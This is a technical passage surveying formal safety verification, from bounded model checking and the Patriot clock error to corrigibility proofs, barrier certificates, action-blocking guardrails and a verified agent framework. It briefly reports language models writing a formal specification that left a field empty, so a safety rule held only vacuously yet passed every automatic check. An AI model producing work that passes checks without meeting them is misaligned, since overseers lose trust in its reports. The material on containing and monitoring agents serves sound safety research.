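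The computer then adds this set to the initial states and repeats the process. If a round adds no new states, the accumulated set is an inductive invariant, which completes the proof. If the enlarged set leads to a bad state, the alarm may be false, since the set can contain states that the system never reaches. The computer then starts again with a larger $k$.

For the draining tank, the only level reachable in one step is 3, but the interpolant might be "at most 100". Another round starting from all levels up to 100 produces nothing above 100, so the proof is finished. With a less helpful interpolant, such as "exactly 3", each round might add only one level, which would be no quicker than visiting every level. According to Clarke and colleagues, Kenneth McMillan, who introduced the method, found that it finished before the completeness threshold in every example he tried, although nothing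 guarantees this.

Property-directed reachability, also known as IC3, avoids long formulas altogether and considers only one step at a time. It keeps a series of sets $F_0, F_1, F_2$ and so on. $F_0$ contains the initial states, and each $F_i$ contains every state reachable within $i$ steps, possibly along with others that are not. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Look for a state in the latest set that leads to a bad state in one step.
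2. Check whether any state in the set before it leads to that state.
3. If none does, delete the state, together with any others that the same reasoning excludes.
4. If one does, go back to that earlier state and repeat the check. A chain that goes all the way back to an initial state is a real counterexample.
5. Once no state in the latest set leads to a bad one, add another set. If two neighbouring sets become equal, stop, because they form an inductive invariant.

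In the four-state machine, $F_0$ contains only A, and $F_1$ starts with all the safe states, A, B and C. State C leads to D, but A does not lead to C, so the algorithm deletes C from $F_1$. It then deletes C from $F_2$ in the same way. Both sets now contain only A and B, which completes the proof. Nobody had to suggest the invariant or choose a value of $k$.

On a finite system, both methods eventually give an answer, but they may need more time or memory than is available. For programs with unlimited memory, the general problem is undecidable, so either method may run forever.

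### What bounded checks catch and miss

The main argument for bounded checks is that they find real bugs quickly. Biere and colleagues report a test on 13 IBM hardware designs with known bugs that took between 5 and 38 steps to appear. A bounded check with a new solver called Chaff found all 13, each in less than seven minutes. IBM's own model checker, which computed the whole set of reachable states, failed on three of the designs in both configurations tested. The bounded check's advantage shrinks as bugs take more steps to appear. Companies therefore often ran a bounded check first and attempted a full proof only when the bounded check became too slow.

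A counterexample from a bounded check is also a path that the model can actually take from an initial state. Induction can give false alarms, as it did with state C, and someone then has to find out whether that state can occur.

In software, the bound usually applies to the size of the input or the number of times a loop runs. People trust small bounds because they expect errors to show up early. *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety of Array Traversing Programs* (Reinhard, Fasse and Jacobs, 2023) gives a simple example in which small bounds miss an error. An array of size $s$ has positions 0 to $s-1$. A program counts $i$ from 0 to $s-2$ and reads position $i+2$ each time. If the size is 0 or 1, the loop never runs, so no error occurs. If the size is 2, the program reads position 2, which is outside the array. Someone who checked only sizes 0 and 1 would wrongly conclude that the program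 is safe.

Reinhard and colleagues then found a completeness threshold for all programs of this type. Suppose the loop runs from $L$ to $s-R$ and reads position $i+Z$. The first position it reads is $L+Z$, which is invalid if it is negative. The last is $s-R+Z$, which is past the end if $Z \ge R$. Neither condition depends on $s$, so checking any single size large enough for the loop to run ($s \ge L+R$) shows whether the program is safe for arrays of every size. In the example, checking size 2 would have been enough.

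Reinhard and colleagues worked this out by hand for simple loops that do not allocate or free memory. Most programs are far more complicated. *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety* (2023) warns that bounded proofs for programs without a known threshold "can easily convey a false sense of correctness".

Amusuo, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Do Unit Proofs Work?*, measured how much such checks catch in real software. They took 89 known memory errors in four operating systems for embedded devices and restored them by undoing the fixes. Team members who knew which functions were affected, but not what the errors were, then wrote 73 "unit proofs". Each is a bounded check of one function and some of the code it calls, with simple stand-ins for everything else. They started every loop bound at 1 and raised it only when the check could not otherwise reach some line of code.

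These checks found 66 of the 89 errors (74%) and 19 previously unknown errors. Half of the proofs that Amusuo and colleagues timed took 72 minutes or less to write, and the median running time was 25 seconds. They estimated that an engineer could check about 1,200 lines of code a day, whereas Amazon's cloud division had reported that a new engineer took a month to check 1,500 lines.

The team found another eight errors after changing the checks. Finding three of them required more source files, but the other five had been beyond the bound. Most of these five involved copying text into a space of fixed size. The error occurs only when the text is too long for the space, but a check reaches the copying line even with one character of text, so the team's rule gave no reason to raise the bound. In one case, the text had to be 32 characters long to cause the error, and the limit was 20.

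The checker ran out of memory on ten of the 15 errors the team never caught. Most of the others involved functions or timer events that it could not handle, or code that had changed too much since the repair. Lack of memory therefore caused more misses than bounds that were too low. The two problems are connected, though, because small bounds keep memory use down.

The 74% may be too favourable for errors in general. The people writing the proofs knew that each function contained an error, which may have made them more persistent. Somebody had also already found all 89 errors, so the sample probably contains few that appear only after months of continuous running.

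### Failures after long running times

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which hit an army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), traced the failure to a clock error that grew the longer the system ran.

The clock counted tenths of a second. To convert the count to seconds, the computer multiplied it by 0.1, but 0.1 has no exact binary form and the computer kept only 24 bits. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, calculated that the stored value was too small by a factor of $1 - 2^{-20}$, an error of about one part in a million. Each tick added about 95 nanoseconds to the total error. After 8 hours, or 28,800 seconds, the error was 0.0275 seconds. The battery at Dhahran had been running for about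 100 hours, so its error was

$$360{,}000 \times 2^{-20} \approx 0.343\ \text{seconds}.$$

After detecting a missile, the radar predicted where it would appear next and searched only a small area around that point. GAO calculated that a timing error of 0.343 seconds moved this area by 687 metres, which implies a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. GAO elsewhere gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, which would make the shift about 575 metres. The radar would have missed the missile with either shift.

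The radar needed only the time between two pulses, so clock errors should have nearly cancelled, because both times would have been wrong by almost the same amount. Skeel explained that they did not cancel because programmers had added a more accurate way to convert clock times during the conflict but had not used it in all of the half dozen or so places that needed it. The computer therefore subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, which left the whole accumulated error in the result.

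The Army had enough information to predict the failure. The Patriot's designers had expected it to run for only a few hours in one place. Two weeks before the attack, Israeli data showed that the search area had shifted by 20% after 8 hours. At that rate, the shift would reach 50% after 20 hours, and the system would lose its target. According to GAO, Army officials did not use the data to calculate this limit because they assumed that nobody ran the system for so long. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number. The corrected software arrived in Dhahran the day after the attack. It is less clear whether a working radar would have saved the soldiers, because Skeel also noted serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

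Rebooting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, just as emptying the tank resets its level. If the crew had rebooted every 8 hours, the shift would never have exceeded 20%. An 8-hour test would then have been enough to rule out this fault permanently, because every period would have started from the same clock reading.

The Boeing 787 had a similar fault with a much longer delay. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned that a 787 left on for 248 days in a row could lose all its alternating-current power, and possibly go out of control. The cause was a software counter in the units that control the generators, which would overflow after that time. The FAA did not give the size of the counter, but the figure fits a signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second:

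$$\frac{2^{31}}{100 \times 86{,}400} \approx 248.55\ \text{days}.$$

Aircraft have several generators so that one failure does not cut off the power. The extra generators did not protect against this bug, because units switched on together would also overflow together. IndustryWeek's *FAA Warns Boeing 787 Bug Could Shut Off Aircraft Power* quotes the FAA as warning that all four would shut down at once, "regardless of flight phase". Boeing found the problem itself, in laboratory tests according to press reports quoted in *Boeing 787 integer overflow bug* (2015), a pilots' forum discussion. The FAA first ordered airlines to switch the power off at regular intervals. It later replaced that order with *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), which requires new software.

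A bounded check that starts when the power comes on cannot feasibly reach either fault. If each clock tick is one step, the Patriot loses its target after 720,000 steps, and a counter like the one inferred for the 787 overflows after more than two billion. If the engineer instead lets the counter start at any value, the solver can choose the highest one, 2,147,483,647, and the next tick causes the overflow. An induction proof examines this same single step, and the check can give the same kind of false alarm. For example, if airlines did switch the power off every 100 days, the counter would never get that high, but the engineer would have to add that rule to the model before the solver could prove the aircraft safe.

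## Long-run guarantees for systems that contain neural networks

In the tank and aircraft examples, an engineer can read the rule behind each step. When a neural network chooses the actions, that rule is a calculation with thousands to billions of learned numbers, and nobody knows in advance which conditions it preserves. Some methods therefore guarantee safety only up to a fixed horizon, while others train the network together with a proof that covers all time.

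### Deciding whether an agent will ever misbehave

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, argues for a fixed horizon. An agent is corrigible if people can correct it or shut it down. Nayebi claims that no program can decide in general whether an agent will ever violate this property, but that a program can quickly decide whether the agent could do so within a set number of steps.

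The first claim rests on the halting problem. In 1936, Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Nayebi's proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is a verifier that always finishes and that correctly determines, for any agent in any environment, whether the agent has some chance of ever misbehaving.
2. Take any program $P$, and build an agent that runs $P$, misbehaves once if $P$ stops, and otherwise does nothing.
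3. This agent misbehaves if and only if $P$ stops.
4. The verifier's answer would therefore reveal whether $P$ stops. Since no program can do that for every $P$, the verifier cannot exist.

The proof is valid, but it rules out only a verifier that gives a correct answer for *every* agent. It still allows a verifier that sometimes answers "don't know". It also allows an engineer to design an agent together with a proof of its safety, because a computer then only has to check that proof. This can be easy. For example, checking a single step proves that the draining tank never overflows.

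Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) prove a similar impossibility result in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* and draw the same distinction. Components that provably have the desired property can be combined in ways that preserve it, which gives infinitely many systems that provably have it too. They also concede that the question is decidable in principle for real computers, because real computers have finite memory. However, the number of possible states doubles with every bit of memory.

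*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) objects that solving restricted cases does not give a general guarantee. That is true, but someone who deploys one system needs a guarantee only for that system. Nayebi himself doubts that people will use only agents they can verify. He is also concerned with agents that an attacker has altered, whose proofs may no longer apply. Operators could refuse to run any agent without a valid proof, but this works only if the attacker cannot bypass the check.

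A language model always finishes its response if developers cap the length, and a filter can then check that response. Melo and colleagues warn that if a programmer puts the same model in a loop to make an agent, the loop may never end, and a check designed for one response may not cover the whole run. They suggest forcing the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps, which makes its behaviour decidable again. But as with the acid in the tank, stopping the agent does not prevent harm that its earlier actions will cause later.

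### Testing for a probability of zero

In his second claim, Nayebi calls an agent safe up to horizon $H$ if its probability of misbehaving within $H$ steps is exactly zero. He argues that a randomised program can decide this quickly, with only a small chance of error. The program simulates the agent many times, adds noise to each result to protect privacy, and averages the noisy results. It outputs "SAFE" if the average is below ¼.

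If an agent misbehaves in 10% of runs, the average will be close to 0.1, so the program will almost certainly output "SAFE". Running more simulations makes this wrong output even more likely.

A lower threshold would catch this agent but miss others that misbehave less often. Even without the noise, ruling out a rate of one in a million with 95% confidence takes about three million clean runs, and ruling out one in a billion takes about three billion. No number of clean runs can show that the probability is exactly zero.

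Sampling can do so only if the engineer assumes a gap, for example that every agent either never misbehaves or misbehaves in at least 1% of runs. About 300 clean runs would then be enough for 95% confidence. Nayebi's proof does not rely on such a gap, and a gap would be hard to justify for an agent that an attacker may have altered to misbehave only rarely.

A cleverer algorithm is unlikely to make the claim true. Suppose an agent picks random values for all 100 yes-or-no variables in a logical formula, then misbehaves if those values make the formula true. Its probability of misbehaving is zero if and only if the formula has no solution. A quick test for whether that probability is zero would therefore quickly solve every problem that engineers give to SAT solvers, and most computer scientists believe no such test exists. Safety within a fixed horizon is still decidable when the number of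 possible runs is finite, because a program can examine them all. But as with bounded model checking, the time this takes can grow exponentially.

### Certificates that cover all time

A *certificate* is a function $V$ that gives each state a number, chosen so that a condition on single steps proves something about every run. The simplest kind is a barrier function. In a slightly simplified version of the definition used by Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, there must be a threshold $\delta$ such that:

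- $V(s) \le \delta$ for every initial state $s$.
- $V(s) > \delta$ for every bad state $s$.
- If $V(s) \le \delta$, then $V(s') \le \delta$ for every state $s'$ that can follow $s$.

The states with $V(s) \le \delta$ form an inductive invariant. For the draining tank, $V$ can be the level and $\delta$ can be 100. Every safe system has a barrier function, so the difficulty is finding one.

A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles at a target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. Suppose a drain removes half the contents of a tank each day before the controller adds 3 units. The level settles at 6, because half of 6 plus 3 is 6. If $V$ is the distance from 6, it halves every day. An empty tank starts with $V = 6$, and $V$ never increases, so the level never rises above 12. The same function therefore also proves that a tank with room for 12 units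 doesn't overflow.

Supermartingales serve the same purpose in systems with random events. Here $V$ is never negative, and its expected value after the next step is at most its current value. The probability that it ever reaches a level $c$ is then at most

$$\frac{V(s_0)}{c}.$$

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains this with a share price that never rises on average. If the price had more than a 1% chance of ever increasing a hundredfold, an investor could profit on average by buying the share and waiting for the increase.

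For example, suppose a tank contains 10 units and overflows at 20. Each day the level rises by 1 with probability ⅓ and falls by 1 with probability ⅔, and the operators close the tank for good once it is empty. Let $V$ be $2^x$, where $x$ is the level. Its expected value the next day is

$$\tfrac13 \cdot 2^{x+1} + \tfrac23 \cdot 2^{x-1} = 2^x.$$

The tank's chance of ever overflowing is therefore at most $2^{10}/2^{20}$, or about one in a thousand. If the operators instead add 10 units whenever the tank is empty, every refill carries about the same risk, and the tank is certain to overflow eventually. The proof no longer works because each refill raises $V$ from 1 to 1,024.

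Lechner and colleagues used neural networks as supermartingales to prove stability under random disturbances. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues later trained controllers with certificates for reach-avoid tasks, in which a system must reach a target without first entering a bad state. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) points out that such methods mostly handle systems with few dimensions, because they divide the state space into cells. With 100 cells along each dimension, a two-dimensional system needs 10,000 cells and a six-dimensional system needs a trillion.

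### Checking a learned certificate

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the usual way to learn a barrier function. Researchers first train a neural network until it meets the barrier conditions at a sample of states. The network may still violate the conditions between those states, so a solver then searches the whole state space for a violation. Researchers can add any violating state it finds to the training data and try again. The network is a valid certificate once the solver shows that no violation exists.

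To check the condition on steps, the solver looks for a state with $V(s) \le \delta$ that can lead to a state with $V(s') > \delta$. The training method does not have to be reliable, because a flawed certificate will fail the check. In version 2.0 of the *Safeguarded AI* thesis, Ammann argues that such certificates can be far easier to check than to find.

Checking whether a neural network is a valid barrier can still take a long time. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which are off (output zero) when their input is negative and otherwise on (output the input unchanged). The network is a linear formula for any fixed pattern of on and off units, but 40 units have about a trillion possible patterns. Solvers therefore try to rule out many patterns at once. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives an exact condition for deciding whether a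 ReLU network is a valid barrier.

*Neural Model Checking* (2024) applies the same idea to computer hardware. The hardware contains no neural network, but the proof uses one to learn a ranking function, a number that keeps falling until some required event occurs, such as a reply to a request. A bounded check of one step confirms that the number falls, so the event must eventually occur.

An option that requires less computation is to check the certificate while the system is running. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) presents a monitor that examines only states near the current one. It needs no access to the controller, but it can warn of violations only within a finite prediction horizon.

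### The sizes of systems verified so far

Alavi and colleagues certified the largest systems by far. Their method took about 13 minutes for a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and 9 minutes for a road network with 1,000, and both guarantees hold for unlimited time. Two more general methods certified a two-variable population model in 48 and 86 seconds, but neither could certify the three-variable version within 12 hours.

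The new method scales so well because it applies only to monotone systems, in which raising one variable never lowers any variable later. In many traffic models, for example, adding cars to a road now never leads to fewer cars later. The method also requires that a bad state stay bad if any variable increases. The worst case in each cell is then always at a corner, so the computer needs to check only the corners. Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but their experiments used systems that were already monotone. Their data also came from a simulator, so the guarantee depends on the simulator's accuracy.

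Time-bounded methods instead calculate, one step at a time, which states the system could reach. They usually overestimate this set, and the errors can grow from step to step. The systems in recent tests are small:

- *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses a quadrotor with six state variables and a controller with two hidden layers of 32 units.
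- *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) presents a six-variable aircraft model as a larger benchmark and follows it for up to 20 steps.
- *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) follows a six-variable drone for 20 seconds. An ordinary network failed the check, while one trained on adversarial examples passed.
- *PCA-DDReach* (2025) covers five seconds of a quadcopter's flight, with 99.99% confidence instead of a proof.

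In these tests, general methods struggle with more than a few variables whether or not the guarantee has a time limit, and a special structure such as monotonicity helps much more than a time limit does. The tests therefore don't suggest that unlimited time is the main obstacle. The controllers are also tiny. *Closing the Loop* (2026) tests nine benchmarks from a 2025 competition, and its controllers include one with two hidden layers of 25 units each and one with three hidden layers totalling 220 units. None of these results comes close to a proof about a large language model.

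### Small risks at every step

A limit on the risk of each step guarantees less over a long run, in the same way as a limit on errors in the world model. If every step has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in a million steps is about 63%. An agent that takes one action per second reaches a million steps in less than 12 days. To keep the total risk over those steps to 1%, the limit per step would have to be about one in a hundred million. No fixed positive limit can keep the total below 1% forever, but a shrinking one can. If the limit at step $t$ is $0.01/(t(t+1))$, the limits add up to 1% over all time. By the millionth step, however, the agent may take only actions whose risk is below about one in a hundred trillion.

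Nayebi's guarantee for agents that act over many rounds has a similar weakness. The agent's objective weights round $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is less than 1, so a late violation barely lowers the total. An agent very close to optimal may therefore commit one. His bound on the probability of any violation grows in proportion to the sum of $\gamma^{-t}$ over all rounds. For $\gamma = 0.9$, this sum is about 203 for 30 rounds and 339,000 for 100.

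Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail that estimates the risk of each action before the agent takes it. The guardrail assigns probabilities to many theories of how the world works and updates these probabilities as new data arrive. It then finds the highest probability of harm from the proposed action under any theory that is still plausible, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a limit $C$.

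Their main theorem gives conditions under which this estimate is trustworthy. The guardrail keeps a theory if its probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of that theory and every more probable one. Suppose the true theory is among the candidates, with initial probability $p$. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta p$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the guardrail never discards the true theory and so never underestimates an action's risk. For example, if $p$ is 1% and $\delta$ is 5%, any $\alpha$ below 0.0005 is small enough.

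This guarantee has no time limit, but it concerns the risk estimate for each action, and the risks still add up. Bengio and colleagues calculate that an agent taking 25 actions, each with a 10% risk of harm, has a 93% chance of causing harm. In their experiment, an agent chose repeatedly among ten options, and any reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the episode. One guardrail used the true risk of every option. It prevented almost all explosions when $C$ was low enough, but with $C$ at 10%, an explosion often occurred within the 25 steps allowed. A more cautious guardrail, which had to estimate the risks and had $\alpha$ close to 0, kept explosions rare by blocking almost every action, so the agent earned little reward.

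Whether the guardrail catches deferred harm depends on how its designers define harm. Bengio and colleagues allow any definition that a theory can assign a probability to, but the guardrail in their worked example checks only the state immediately after the action. Pouring acid into the tank would pass that check, because the wall is still intact a moment later.

### A proof about the agent's interface

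The total risk does not grow this way if a proof completely rules out an event at every step. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) gives such a proof for an agent framework, the ordinary software that carries out a language model's requests. The proof assumes nothing about the model, so it has to show that the framework follows its policy even if the model can request any action at any time.

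Moon and Varshney verified PocketFlow, a small framework, using an interface of four action types. Its policy lets the agent read files only inside its workspace, use only approved tools, and continue only up to a step limit. They proved by induction that an abstract model of the framework follows the policy at every step, and that every step of the detailed model corresponds to one in the abstract model. The general theorem covers runs of any length, although PocketFlow's step limit ends every run. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, verified each path through the software in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

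This does not contradict Nayebi's impossibility result, even though the model can be arbitrary. Moon and Varshney never have to predict whether the model will request a forbidden action, because the framework rejects any such request.

The guarantee depends on every external effect passing through the verified interface. If a fault in the operating system gives the agent another way to act, the proof does not apply. The interface also has to be narrow. If it includes a general command line, a single permitted action can do almost anything.

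The policy can also be faulty. Moon and Varshney used language models to write the formal specifications. In one test, the models had access to the framework's code and detected that the template they had to use did not match it. They left a field empty, so the safety rule about that field held only because it had nothing to apply to. The specification still passed all three automatic quality checks.

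Even a correct policy of this kind does not restrict what the agent writes. If one of the approved tools sends messages to patients, the agent can recommend a dangerous dose in every message without violating the policy at any step.

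## Predictive controllers and states with no safe way out

A certificate specifies in advance which states a system can safely enter. Many robots and vehicles instead compute a short plan while they run and revise it constantly. Such a plan can be harmless throughout and still end in a state from which harm is unavoidable. Engineers can prevent this by restricting the states in which a plan may end.

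### Planning a few steps at a time

*Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (Fink, 2021) describes the standard method. The controller measures the current state, computes the best plan for the next $N$ steps, and carries out only the first action. It then measures and plans again, so the horizon moves forward one step each time.

Let $f$ be the model, which gives the next state for any state and action. As before, $B$ is the set of bad states and $P$ the set of permitted actions. In each round the controller solves this problem:

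$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{N-1}}\ \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} c(s_i, a_i) + c_{\text{end}}(s_N)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad s_{i+1} = f(s_i, a_i),\quad a_i \in P,\quad s_i \notin B,\quad s_N \in Z,$$

where $s_0$ is the measured state. The cost $c$ measures whatever the operators want to keep low, such as fuel use or distance from a target. The terminal cost $c_{\text{end}}$ puts a price on the state in which the plan ends, and the terminal set $Z$ limits which states those can be. Both are optional. Without a terminal set, a plan may end in any state that isn't already bad.

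Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). It can brake at up to 5 m/s², its controller plans 1 second ahead, and the cost favours speed. There is no terminal set. When the wall is 30 metres away, a plan to hold speed covers 20 metres and ends 10 metres short of the wall, so the controller accepts it. But the distance the car needs to stop is

$$\frac{v^2}{2 \times 5} = \frac{400}{10} = 40\ \text{metres}.$$

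Even if the car braked fully at this point, it would hit the wall at 10 m/s. But it holds its speed until the wall is 20 metres away, when a collision first appears in the plan. Full braking from there only reduces the impact speed to about 14 m/s. Planning more often would not help, because every plan was accurate for the second it covered.

### Inevitable collision states

At 30 metres the car is in what roboticists call an inevitable collision state. *Inevitable collision states*, the paper that introduced the idea, defines it as a state from which a collision eventually occurs whatever the system does. If $\Gamma(s)$ is the set of all paths the system can follow from state $s$, the inevitable collision states are

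$$\{\,s : \text{every path in } \Gamma(s) \text{ enters } B \text{ at some time}\,\}.$$

*Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) points out that a single collision-free path is enough to show that a state has a safe way out.

The car is in a doomed state when its distance $d$ to the wall is less than $v^2/10$. The doomed zone is 2.5 metres deep at 5 m/s, 40 metres at 20 m/s, and 160 metres at 40 m/s. *The region of inevitable collision*, a passage from a textbook on motion planning, gives the extreme case of a vehicle 2 metres from a large wall at 100 km/h. At low speeds the doomed states are nearly the same as the collisions, so checking the present state works well for slow machines and badly for fast ones.

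The waste tank is in a similar position once it contains the acid, since no later action by the controller can prevent the leak.

Wiltz, Tan and Dimarogonas (2023) observe in *Construction of Control Barrier Functions Using Predictions with Finite Horizon* that proving a state is not doomed generally means following a path forever. It is enough instead to find a path to somewhere the system can safely remain, which for a car is usually a standstill. Wiltz and colleagues consider a vehicle that cannot stop because its speed has a positive minimum. If it is at least two turning radii from an obstacle, plus a small margin, it can drive in a circle indefinitely.

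Moving obstacles make this much harder, because a place that is safe now may not stay safe. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* concludes that, in general, nobody can ensure safety forever, though it does so in two special cases. It also criticizes most earlier methods for approximating the states with no safe way out as either far too cautious or lacking a proper guarantee.

### Recursive feasibility

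A planning problem is *feasible* if at least one plan satisfies all its conditions. A controller has *recursive feasibility* if, once its planning problem is feasible, the problem remains feasible in every later round. Without this property, a controller can run normally for a while and then reach a state where no acceptable plan exists.

Fink demonstrates this in a simulation of an object that must not pass position 10. The object starts at about 7.3, moving towards the limit at a speed of 10, and can slow down by at most 1 per step. The controller plans five steps ahead. Without a terminal set, it finds a plan in each of the first five rounds, but in the sixth no plan exists and the program stops with an error. With a suitable terminal set, the controller brakes as hard as possible from the start, and the object stays within the limit.

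The terminal set has to be *control invariant*, which means that it contains no bad states and that each of its states has at least one permitted action that keeps the system in the set. An inductive invariant has to hold after every permitted step, but here one such action is enough because the controller can choose it.

The proof reuses the old plan:

1. Suppose the controller has a plan with actions $a_0, \dots, a_{N-1}$ and states $s_0, \dots, s_N$, where $s_N$ is in $Z$.
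2. It carries out $a_0$. If the model is right, the system is now in $s_1$.
3. The remaining actions $a_1, \dots, a_{N-1}$ still lead safely to $s_N$.
4. Since $Z$ is control invariant, some permitted action $a'$ leads from $s_N$ to another state in $Z$.
5. The sequence $a_1, \dots, a_{N-1}, a'$ is therefore an acceptable $N$-step plan. The controller may find a better one, but at least one exists.

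By induction, an acceptable plan exists in every later round and the system never enters a bad state, so a horizon of 1 second can give a guarantee for all time.

For the car, let $Z$ contain every state with $d \ge v^2/10$. This set is control invariant. If the car brakes fully for a short time $\tau$, its distance to the wall falls by $v\tau - 2.5\tau^2$. Its stopping distance falls from $v^2/10$ to $(v - 5\tau)^2/10$, which is the same reduction. A car that had enough room to stop therefore still does, and once stopped it can stay where it is.

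Holding 20 m/s for the next second takes the car 20 metres closer to the wall and must leave 40 metres for braking, so the controller can accept this plan only if the car is at least 60 metres from the wall. At 50 metres, it can plan to hold speed for half a second and then brake. At 40 metres, it has to brake at once. The controller still plans only 1 second ahead, but it never brings the car to the state at 30 metres where the first controller detected no problem.

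Step 2 of the proof assumes that the model predicts the next state exactly. If a wet road reduces the braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 50 metres to stop, and it will crash if it waits until 40 to brake. The remedy is a *robust* invariant set, in which the system can remain under every disturbance within stated bounds. If braking may be anywhere between 4 and 5 m/s², the car must leave $v^2/8$ metres to stop, and the last point at which it can hold its speed moves from 60 metres to 70. *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback* (2025) proves recursive feasibility for nonlinear systems with disturbances in this way, provided that its terminal set is robustly invariant.

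The guarantee also depends on how often the controller can update its input. *Safe Adaptive-Sampling Control via Robust M-Step Hold Model Predictive Control* (Schutz, Vallon and Borrelli, 2026) studies linear systems whose controller saves computation by holding each input for $M$ steps. The terminal set has to account for the hold, since a state that is safe with ten corrections per second may be unsafe with one per second. The controller can switch to a slower rate only if a robustly safe plan exists at that rate from the current state.

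### Emptied reservoirs and lost bishops

A planner can also use up something it will need later. Suppose a hydroelectric reservoir holds 100 units of water. Electricity from one unit sells for 50 in July and slightly less in August and September, but for 90 in December. In July the operator computes the most profitable plan for the next three months. Water left at the end of September has no value in that calculation, so the best plan uses all 100 units in July and earns 5,000. The same water would have earned 9,000 in December.

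A six-month plan would include December and keep the water. So would a three-month plan with a terminal value above 50 for each unit left at the end. The terminal value is the terminal cost from the planning problem with its sign reversed, and it represents everything that happens after the horizon. At a value of 40, the reservoir empties as before. At 60, the plan keeps the water through July but would sell it all if the price rose briefly to 70. The right value is what the water will later earn, but working that out requires the forecast that the short plan avoided. A minimum final level, which is a terminal set, protects the reserve at any price.

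A terminal cost penalizes plans that end in a bad state, but the planner may still choose such a plan if the gain within the horizon is large enough. A planner with only a terminal cost can therefore choose a plan that leads to a crash just after the horizon. A terminal set rules out plans that end in a bad state.

Chess programs showed a stranger version of the problem, which Berliner (1973) named the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*. He traced it to the way a program's evaluation of positions interacts with its rules for ending a search. ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* illustrates the effect with a position from Berliner's doctoral thesis, in which any human player can see that White is about to lose the bishop on a4 to Black's pawns. Early programs, which looked about three half-moves ahead (a half-move is one move by one player), could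 make serious mistakes in such positions.

Suppose Black threatens to take White's bishop, worth about three pawns, and White can't save it. After any quiet move by White, the search finds the capture and scores the position at minus three. But White can also advance a pawn to attack Black's queen. Black has to respond and takes the pawn, White makes another move, and the three-half-move search ends with the bishop still on the board. This line scores only minus one, so the program gives up the pawn. On the next turn it may do the same with another pawn. When it runs out of such moves, Black takes the bishop, and White has lost five pawns' worth of material instead of three.

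The car's controller only failed to account for the wall, but the chess program sacrificed pawns to push the loss of its bishop beyond its search depth. Other optimizers can have the same incentive, and searching deeper does not always remove it. In a search of five half-moves, sacrificing two pawns in a row still delays the capture long enough and scores better than losing the bishop. The sacrifices stop scoring better only at seven half-moves, where the delay takes three pawns, which together are worth as much as the bishop.

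### Longer horizons, safe endpoints and backup plans

A longer horizon can keep the car safe without a terminal set. If the car never exceeds 20 m/s and replans every tenth of a second, a horizon of 4.1 seconds guarantees safety. After the car carries out the first tenth of a second of a collision-free plan, 4 seconds of the plan remain. Full braking would stop the car within that time, and in no more distance than the rest of the plan covers. On ice, with braking of 1 m/s², the horizon would have to be 20.1 seconds.

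This calculation works because a car's stopping times are easy to find. Lunardi, La Rocca and colleagues note in *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) that a sufficiently long horizon always gives recursive feasibility, but that the required length is in general unknown. Even when it is known, computing a solution over a horizon that long may take too much time.

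The simplest terminal set contains only *equilibria*, states in which the system can remain. These are usually easy to identify, but requiring every plan to end in one restricts the system severely. If every 1-second plan must end with the car stopped, the car can never go faster than 5 m/s, because it can slow by only 5 m/s in a second. At 20 m/s it would have no acceptable plan, even on an empty road.

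Engineers can enlarge such a set by working backward. For linear systems, Fink starts from a resting state, adds every state from which one action leads there, then repeats the step with the enlarged set. With steps of a tenth of a second, the first round for the car adds speeds up to 0.5 m/s with 2.5 centimetres of room, and the second adds speeds up to 1 m/s with 10 centimetres. After 40 rounds the set reaches 20 m/s with 40 metres. The set is control invariant after every round, so stopping early still keeps the car safe but restricts its movement more.

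Nonlinear systems rarely allow this. In a robot arm, how quickly one joint can stop depends on the position and speed of the others, and the set has no simple formula, so researchers approximate it, often with a neural network. In *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) warn that the usual guarantee no longer holds if the approximation is not exactly control invariant, even if it errs on the side of caution.

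In the car example, suppose someone removes every state with a speed between 8 and 12 m/s from the correct set. All the remaining states are safe, but the set is no longer control invariant, because a car at 12.2 m/s with barely enough room to stop must brake, and braking takes it into the removed states. A controller that uses this set as a terminal set may report that no plan exists even though the car is in no danger.

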